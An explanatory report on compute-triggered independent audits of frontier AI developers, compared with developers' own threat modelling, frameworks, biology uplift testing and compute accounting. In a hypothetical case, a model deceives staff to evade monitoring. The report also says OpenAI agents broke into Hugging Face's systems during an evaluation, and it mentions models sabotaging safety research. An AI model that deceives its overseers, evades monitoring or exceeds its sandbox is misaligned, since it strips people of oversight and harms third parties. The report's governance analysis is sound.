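# Independent audits of frontier AI developers triggered by training compute, compared with developers' own threat modelling

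## What are compute-threshold audits, and what are they compared with?

A compute-threshold audit is an independent examination that the law requires of an AI developer once it trains a model with more than a set amount of computation. The requirement usually also depends on company size, measured for example by annual revenue. The idea became law in the United States in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, describes the annual outside audit, which begins on January 1, 2028, as an obligation with no analog in California or New York law. Several bills in Congress would also require independent audits, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI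 Safety Requirements* (2026). As of December 2026, no developer owes such an audit under US law.

The case for audits depends largely on what two existing safeguards leave undone. Developers do threat modelling, which means working out how someone could cause serious harm with a model, and they monitor their models after release. Existing rules rely heavily on this work. The law firm Cooley points out in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that California, New York and the European Union generally have developers assess and disclose their own risks, and that Illinois adds independent verification.

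### The basic terms

During training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that analogy, FLOP per second is the car's speed. If 20,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second, together they perform 8 × 10^18 per second and pass 10^26 operations, the threshold in Illinois, after about 145 days.

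The US state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A chatbot model that took 3 × 10^26 would qualify, but a model that can only predict the shapes of proteins would not, however much compute its training took, because the Illinois definition covers only models designed for generality and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Researchers often use the word "frontier" differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for such audits, applies it to any AI system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A system could meet this definition but not the legal one, since a developer might reach high performance with less compute than the legal threshold.

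Threat modelling starts from a possible harm and works backwards. A developer might ask whether a small criminal gang could use its model to shut down a hospital's computers. The gang would have to find a way in, write the attack software and avoid detection, and each step takes skills that most gangs lack. The developer then asks which of those skills the model could supply. It uses the answers to decide what to test for and which safeguards to build.

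The testing itself is evaluation, which Brundage and colleagues define broadly as any activity that measures or analyses properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it. Having the model attack twenty practice networks and counting how many it breaks into is an evaluation. Verification is narrower and confirms whether a specific claim is true. Their example is a training-compute figure, which an outsider could check against the developer's records of chip use. They also mention that METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

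An audit may include both activities, but it is more structured than either. A qualified party systematically compares an organisation's claims and practices with evidence and with a standard. For example, if a company has promised in writing to test every new model for hacking ability before release, an auditor would list the models released that year, ask for the dated test records of each, interview the staff who ran the tests and report any gaps. This would be a compliance audit, because it checks whether the company kept its promise. An adequacy assessment would examine whether the promised tests were any good. Audits also differ in how much confidence they can justify, and Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale for this.

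Post-release monitoring means watching how a released model behaves and how people use it, and reporting incidents. For example, a company's software might flag an account that has asked the model to probe the login pages of forty banks, and an employee would then review and suspend the account. This differs from what Brundage and colleagues call "continuous monitoring", which means watching for changes at a company that could invalidate an earlier audit's conclusions.

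Outside the statutes, people use these terms loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" to cover assessment, evaluation, auditing and verification by outsiders. The speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk at an event held by the research organisation FAR.AI, counted two or three definitions of "audit" in one day, ranging from checks built into computer chips to the verification of corporate practices.

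### Four separate choices

Designing a system of scrutiny involves at least four largely independent choices. Much of the confusion about audits comes from treating "audit", "mandatory" and "before release" as inseparable.

One design choice is what triggers an audit. Training compute is a popular trigger, although it measures an input to a model and is only a rough guide to what the model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore treats a threshold as a filter that selects models for a closer look, not as proof that they are dangerous. Brundage and colleagues would rather define the frontier by capability, which is more closely related to risk, but they concede that proxies such as compute are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. Company size can also be a trigger, and lawmakers often combine it with compute. A draft federal bill by the developer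 Anthropic builds on a framework that covers companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports. An event, such as a serious incident or a major training run, can also trigger an audit.

Audits also differ in who does them, and the line between developer and outsider is not always clear. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists three ways for a company to audit itself: with its own team, with a mixed team, or by handing the whole job to an external provider. Even an external provider serves the company's own management and board in this role, so it is a poor substitute for the independent auditor that Illinois wants. Outside auditors may be private firms, non-profits or government agencies.

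Whether audits are compulsory is a separate question from who conducts them. In September 2026 California adopted two laws that regulate who may audit AI systems, but neither obliges a developer to obtain an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that in the same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. No law requires this. In the European Union, developers can choose whether to sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Brundage and colleagues note that those who sign must undergo independent external evaluation, at least if they can find qualified assessors.

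The last choice is whether to scrutinise the model during training, while the company uses it internally, just before release or afterwards. The early stages matter because a model can do harm without reaching a customer, for instance if someone steals its weights or it escapes the control of the company's staff.

The combinations that exist or that someone has proposed vary a good deal:

| Kind of scrutiny | Trigger | Who does it | Compulsory? | When |
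|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary outside evaluation | The developer's own decision, for example because a model may be near a dangerous capability | Outside testers | No | Often before release |
| Compulsory self-assessment (California) | Compute, with further duties for companies above a revenue limit | The developer | Yes, since January 2026 | At release and during internal use |
| Compulsory outside audit (Illinois) | Compute and revenue | An independent third party | Yes, from January 2028 | Every year |
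| Compulsory government evaluation (proposal) | A new frontier model | A federal testing body | It would be | Before release |
| Incident report (Illinois) | A critical safety incident | The developer | Yes, from January 2027 | Within 72 hours of learning of it |

Voluntary outside assessment is the most familiar arrangement. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, presents such assessments as a way to confirm or complement a developer's internal work. It says the right mix depends partly on how close a model is to a capability threshold. The weakness of voluntary assessment is that developers can decline it. Brundage and colleagues add that developers who agree keep considerable power over the terms.

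California requires the developer to assess its own risks but lets it design its own risk management. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes this as trusting the companies, which hold much of the expertise, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Large developers periodically send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, at an address listed on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

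### One developer, from training run to first anniversary

A made-up company, Lakeshore, illustrates the timeline. Lakeshore earned $900 million in 2027. On March 1, 2028, it starts its first training run above 10^26 operations, using the 20,000 chips from the earlier example. The Illinois Act applies in full on these dates.

Lakeshore starts with threat modelling. In the winter before the training run, its safety team considers how people could misuse the planned model, or how the model could escape the company's control, and decides which capabilities would be alarming. The team writes the resulting thresholds and safeguards into Lakeshore's frontier AI framework, the public document that sets out how a large developer handles catastrophic risk.

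Lakeshore appears to qualify as a large frontier developer from the day the training run starts, although the run will not pass 10^26 operations until late July. The Illinois definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who "initiates the training" of a model that will pass that threshold, and Lakeshore also passes the revenue test. Its duty to hire an auditor begins 90 days after the run starts, on May 30. The auditor does not have to start work that day, because the Act requires the company to retain an auditor annually but does not specify when in the year.

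In September the company's engineers start using the finished model to write code. Lakeshore tests it for the capabilities on its list and finds that it is better at hacking than expected. The safety team revisits the threat model, because the gang that could not write its own attack software may now be able to have the AI write it. Illinois requires the framework to cover internal use. The company also sends the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

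In October Lakeshore gives a non-profit early access for two weeks of testing. This is a voluntary outside evaluation and does not count as deployment under the Act, which exempts access given mainly for research or evaluation.

The model goes on sale on November 1, 2028. By that day Lakeshore must have published a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Lakeshore does not need an auditor's approval, and it has not yet had an audit.

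Lakeshore monitors the model continuously from its release. In January, it finds a group using the model to break into small firms' servers and closes the group's accounts. It probably doesn't have to report this to Illinois, because the damage is limited, nobody is hurt, and the statute defines a critical safety incident narrowly. In July, staff discover that the model has been deceiving them in ordinary use, outside any test, to get around the company's monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Lakeshore has 72 hours to tell the agency and the Attorney General. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

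Lakeshore hires its auditor in February 2029 and receives the report in April, when customers have been using the model for five months. This is the only audit in the first year after the release. The auditor reads the unredacted framework and the internal assessments, and describes whether the company substantially complied, where it deviated and how well its internal controls work. Lakeshore then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The deception comes to light in July, too late for this report. The next audit, in early 2030, would address it mainly by checking whether Lakeshore followed the incident procedures in its own framework, because the audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks and transparency, and the 72-hour deadline is in another section.

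If the company had hired the auditor in June 2028, the report might well have arrived before the release. But the model would still have been in training, so the auditor could have examined the framework and the controls, but not a release decision, because there wouldn't have been one yet. An annual audit examines a company over a period, and it doesn't have to take place before any particular model goes on sale.

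People who want each model checked before release are therefore asking for something else. *Check Before Launch*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting of the most powerful models before public release. Such vetting is currently voluntary in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, to evaluate each frontier model before release. Although the evaluation would be mandatory, the evaluators could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead without them if they missed their deadline.

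Brundage and colleagues expect an audit's conclusions to become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose examining slow-changing things such as governance periodically and in depth, holding extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents, and using automated monitoring for the parts that change quickly. The Illinois audit corresponds to the periodic, in-depth examination.

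## How do developers model threats from their own systems?

Lakeshore's safety team did its threat modelling before the training run, and much of what followed depended on it, including the company's tests and the framework its auditor read. Real developers work in a similar order and publish their own frameworks, as several laws now require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one of the more detailed. Its logic is easiest to follow with an example, such as a person with little training who asks a chatbot for help producing a known biological weapon.

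### From a feared harm to a release decision

The developer first decides which harms to plan for. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Testers must also be able to measure the capability. The threat must be new, meaning that the same actor could not have carried it out at the same cost with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research all meet these criteria.

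Next, the team specifies who might misuse the model. A chatbot that explains standard laboratory methods would add little to a state weapons programme, which already employs experts, but it might help a novice a great deal. OpenAI's first biological threshold therefore concerns people with only a basic technical background. When the danger comes from the model itself, the team instead describes a failure, such as the model secretly sabotaging the company's safety research.

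The team then lays out the path to harm. OpenAI's tests divide the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the first idea to release. The actor must pass all five, so the hardest stage matters most. Suppose, as an invented example, that a novice has a 90% chance of passing each of four stages and a 5% chance of passing the fifth. If the stages are independent, the chance of passing all five is about 3%. An AI model that made the four easy stages certain would raise this to only 5%, while one that raised the chance of passing the hard stage to 50% would raise it to about 33%. This is why threat modellers spend so much effort on finding the step that limits the actor.

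Troubleshooting may be one of the things that hold novices back. Textbook knowledge is freely available, but a beginner whose experiment fails often can't tell why. If so, the worrying capability would be giving advice as good as an expert's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, describes this capability roughly as providing detailed and accurate information, similar to talking with a specialist, that lets a novice troubleshoot successfully.

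The team now chooses tests for that capability. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. It can add slower tests, such as having experts try to misuse the model or running laboratory studies. The testers have to try as hard as a real attacker would. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, choose its most powerful settings and give it the best supporting software they have. Developers call this elicitation. It is easy to do badly, so a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. OpenAI therefore treats any single result as a lower bound on what users will eventually get the model to do.

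Developers turn their threat models into rules by setting thresholds. OpenAI sets two for each risk. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new route. In biology, a High model can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. A Critical model can enable an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

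A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. To show that it has guarded against misuse by the novice, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering anyway. It can also argue that monitoring would catch misuse before it did unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. The team chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and the minimum result it must reach.

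Staff then write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group judges how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose tighter conditions. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision.

The same reasoning can also lead a developer to drop a safeguard. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in May 2025 that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. In the biological scenario that worried Anthropic, large numbers of people gain access to a model without safeguards. The company thought a jailbreak that works on every request was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This argument may well be right, but a compliance audit would not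 test it, because such an audit takes the company's standard as given.

### A laboratory test of the novice scenario

Much of the public evidence about novices comes from written tests and planning exercises. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through five tasks. Together the tasks modelled how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The participants received safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

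Seventy-seven participants were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

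Other results were more favourable to the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other, although this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI access made success less likely, to 2.62.

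The trial also showed that the researchers had partly misjudged which steps on the path to harm are hardest. They had expected growing cells to be difficult because it takes hands-on skill usually learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Novices struggled much more with assembling DNA and producing the virus, so a developer that had built its tests around the sterile technique needed to grow cells would have measured the wrong step. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

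This result should give a developer only limited reassurance, because the trial was too small for the success rates it encountered. Its designers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% interval for the main result is also wide. With the internet group's 6.6% as the baseline, AI could have cut the success rate to below 2% or raised it to about 17%.

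The models are also old by now, and the newest in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only partway through. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems specialised for biology that make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, which is where many participants got stuck. They warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Other limits of the trial could make the risk look higher than it is, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project, as a real attacker would.

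A developer's response to such evidence depends on where it puts the burden of proof. If a model counts as safe until someone shows otherwise, the trial is a reason not to restrict mid-2025 models. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has applied the opposite rule, treating models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under that rule, the trial doesn't clear even the models it tested, let alone later ones. OpenAI's biological threshold also gives no number for "meaningful" help, so even with a perfectly precise estimate of 1.4, the company would have to judge whether that much help was meaningful.

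Independent researchers ran the trial, but the industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund it. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

### What the frameworks cover

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, reports in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's current policy dates from July 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

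| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Two for weapons, one for each other risk | High and Critical for each risk |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and an oversight trust as well | The chief executive or a designee, on the advice of an internal group; the board can reverse the decision |
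| Outside input | Review of risk reports, compulsory only in some cases; a roughly annual check of procedure | Outside tests where the company thinks them warranted and they are available |

The most visible difference is cyberattacks, which have no row in Anthropic's table of thresholds. OpenAI has cyber thresholds, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, calls the High threshold vague because it refers to "automating" attacks, when AI might strengthen human attackers enormously before it automates anything. The commentary also finds it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse would have to provide.

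Anthropic and OpenAI both try to define the point at which AI takes over AI research, and their attempts show how hard this risk is to measure. One of Anthropic's tests is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth. In the company's example, developers normally triple both their compute and how efficiently they use it each year, which multiplies effective scale by 9. At double the pace, effective scale would grow by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not consider this test met if AI were speeding up research dramatically while other factors slowed it down by as much. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement and concedes that this has been difficult to define. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the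 time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure, with thresholds called "critical capability levels". In September 2025 the company added one for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list.

The parts of Anthropic's policy that involve outsiders matter most for a comparison with audits. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an external reviewer may receive a nearly complete version and comment publicly on its reasoning. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. However, the policy requires this review only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of the report omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Otherwise, a review takes place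 only if the company chooses to have one or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, requests it. About once a year, the company also commissions a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures. This check is close to a voluntary compliance audit and does not cover whether the procedures led to good decisions.

OpenAI promises less. Its framework provides for outside tests of capabilities and safeguards if the company decides a model warrants them and suitable testers are available. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is equally flexible, stating that the company "may solicit and obtain" input from experts.

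That second framework also sets a much lower bar for severe risk. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties. OpenAI (2026) published the second framework in May and described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. An auditor would therefore have to establish which document a given decision was based on.

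### What developers concluded about their newest models

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities in its framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI based this preliminary conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and published it the next day. The company also promised to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model's cyber capabilities before release, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

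The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it first. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated August 18, still described the update as planned. By then OpenAI had written stricter security requirements and paused the Astra work that did not meet them, while other training and evaluation of Astra continued. It had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

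Whether this amounted to a halt depends on whether requirements drawn up in those few weeks count as the safeguards the framework requires. OpenAI evidently thought they did, or that a preliminary finding did not trigger the rule. A compliance auditor would have had to decide whether to accept either argument. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later began releasing it to selected organisations.

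OpenAI has since added more stages to its procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own standards.

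Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at the first of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, but not at the second, CB-2. CB-1 concerns significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree. At CB-2, a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Nobody can test this directly by having a team build such a weapon, so a finding that a model falls short of CB-2 has to rest on partial tests and expert judgement. Outsiders who see only the conclusion have little evidence for judging it.

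When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, its research threshold at the time. But in its public log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments more subjective than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

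### Why leave this work to the developer?

Much of the argument for self-assessment is that developers know more about their own models than outsiders do. A developer can test versions of a model that outsiders never see, including versions trained not to refuse. It also has the records of earlier incidents and can look inside the model while it runs. A visiting auditor could check a monitoring system that relies on this access but would struggle to build one. OpenAI's new system, for instance, uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, then passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators.

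Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI introduced new restrictions within days of its first worrying results on Astra, while an annual audit might not have looked at the model until months later. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a serious breach, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

The freedom to revise is valuable too, because early rules are often bad. Anthropic's first policy called for a full round of tests every three months. The company found that this led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. If the original interval had been law, a legislature would have had to change it. *Trust but Verify* makes the broader point that governments can entrench ineffective policies by acting too early, but can leave the public exposed by waiting.

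The same episode also illustrates why critics worry about self-assessment. Anthropic extended the interval after reviewing its own compliance and finding that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It also found that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these findings, but it identified the lapses, judged that they posed minimal risk and rewrote the rule without needing outside approval.

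Commercial pressure makes this arrangement harder to trust. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* cites an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days and argues that competition rewards speed. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without them. The board can reverse a decision, but somebody has to alert it to the problem.

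Colleagues may also overlook the same risks. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Until then OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, mainly employees' use of its frontier models and certain large training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. It also concluded that it should not rely solely on sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it tests models, to contain highly capable models. Outsiders might have made the same mistakes, but they would have had less reason to accept the company's ranking of its own risks.

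The most serious objection is that the company can rewrite its thresholds. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, treated persuasion as a major risk, with a Critical level for models that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. The 2025 revision removed persuasion from the framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. The blogger Zvi replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for wider solutions did not relieve the company of responsibility.

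A year later the risk reappeared in a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written partly for the European code of practice and includes harmful manipulation among its four categories. Legal requirements may have prompted OpenAI to include the risk again, but the company still has no worked-out scale for measuring it and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than tests beforehand.

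### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Developers can change the rules they set for themselves, as Anthropic did when it replaced its policy on February 24, 2026. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the stronger safeguards are industry recommendations, and the company says it cannot commit to following those on its own.

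Anthropic's main argument is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic considered this likely enough to prepare for, but did not claim it had already happened. It also found its old lists of required controls too rigid for capabilities nobody had seen yet, so it now asks instead what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

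As well as loosening the rules, the rewrite introduced the regular risk reports, provisions for external review and a public roadmap of safety goals against which Anthropic grades itself. GovAI narrowly sided with Anthropic, reasoning that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company won't follow in practice. In its view, whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

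The new policy is weakest in its conditions for delay. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own safeguards are not yet as good as theirs. Neither condition applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, so the policy does not require a delay in the situation where commercial pressure would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

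Anthropic would reply that pausing alone in such a race achieves little. That may be true, but it is a claim about competitors and the effects of pausing, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer. The policy partly recognises this. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as the chief executive, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also suggests that third parties should eventually decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough.

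Anthropic changed the research threshold at the same time. The 2025 policy had a lower level for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research, which Anthropic was finding hard to rule out in early February. The current policy drops that level and sets the threshold at replacing the company's entire research staff or dramatically speeding up AI progress. It covers some of the earlier concern in a separate category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The change is arguably reasonable, since entry-level automation may not be dangerous in itself. But Anthropic changed a threshold it was close to, and an auditor checking only whether it had followed the policy in force could have found it compliant both before and after the change.

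## How does a training-compute threshold decide who is audited?

Anthropic could change its research threshold because it had written it. A legal trigger for audits has to be one that developers cannot redefine and, ideally, can identify before they finish the model. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have mostly chosen training compute as the trigger.

### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test capabilities only once there is a model to test. Large runs use tens of thousands of chips for months, so companies plan them closely. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, points out that estimating compute in advance allows some precautions, such as better protection against theft, to apply during training.

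Training compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate and fairly hard to manipulate. A company could make its model do badly on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) without making the model any weaker, but cutting training compute would usually produce a weaker model.

Compute has also roughly tracked capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, presents data on 231 language models. Those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next word of a text. The link to useful skills is looser, because compute predicts a model's average performance across many tasks reasonably well but its performance on any particular task poorly. Someone worried about biological weapons cares about a particular task, so a threshold can only be a first filter. *Defending Compute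 Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls this approach "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

High thresholds also exempt universities and small companies, because ten times the compute costs about ten times as much. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for 10^25 operations, so 10^26 would cost around $70 million at the same prices.

### Working out the number

A language model learns from text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights.) Working out how to improve the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

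C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25, but well under half the US threshold of 10^26. Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computation for long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the formula's result is only about 6% too low.

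Many newer models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count towards N. A model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26, more than twenty times as many as Llama had. A sparse model can therefore have a very large number of parameters and still fall below the threshold.

The alternative is to estimate compute from the hardware, as in the earlier calculation with 20,000 chips, and allow for chips running well below their top speed. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, which is within the normal range, they would reach 3.8 × 10^25 operations in about 67 days. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that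 developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean.

### What goes into the total

The US texts also count compute used after the first training run. The engrossed Illinois bill includes any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July 2026, uses almost the same words.

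These later stages used to add little to the total compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning the largest Llama 3 model took about 1% as much compute as the first stage. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons step by step before answering, the later stages took about 20% of the compute budget. With a similar split, a model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its first stage would use about 1.1 × 10^26 in total and cross the US threshold.

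The EU text refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, and an explanatory passage in the law extends this to activities meant to improve the model before release. It is not always clear what to count. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so including the search makes the total several hundred times larger. Erben and colleagues would include the search, because the program generated those moves for its own training and they would be of little use to another model. They would exclude the computation other AI models use to write general-purpose text, since any developer could reuse that text. However, the EU's explanatory passage lists generating such synthetic data among the activities it covers, so a regulator might well count that computation.

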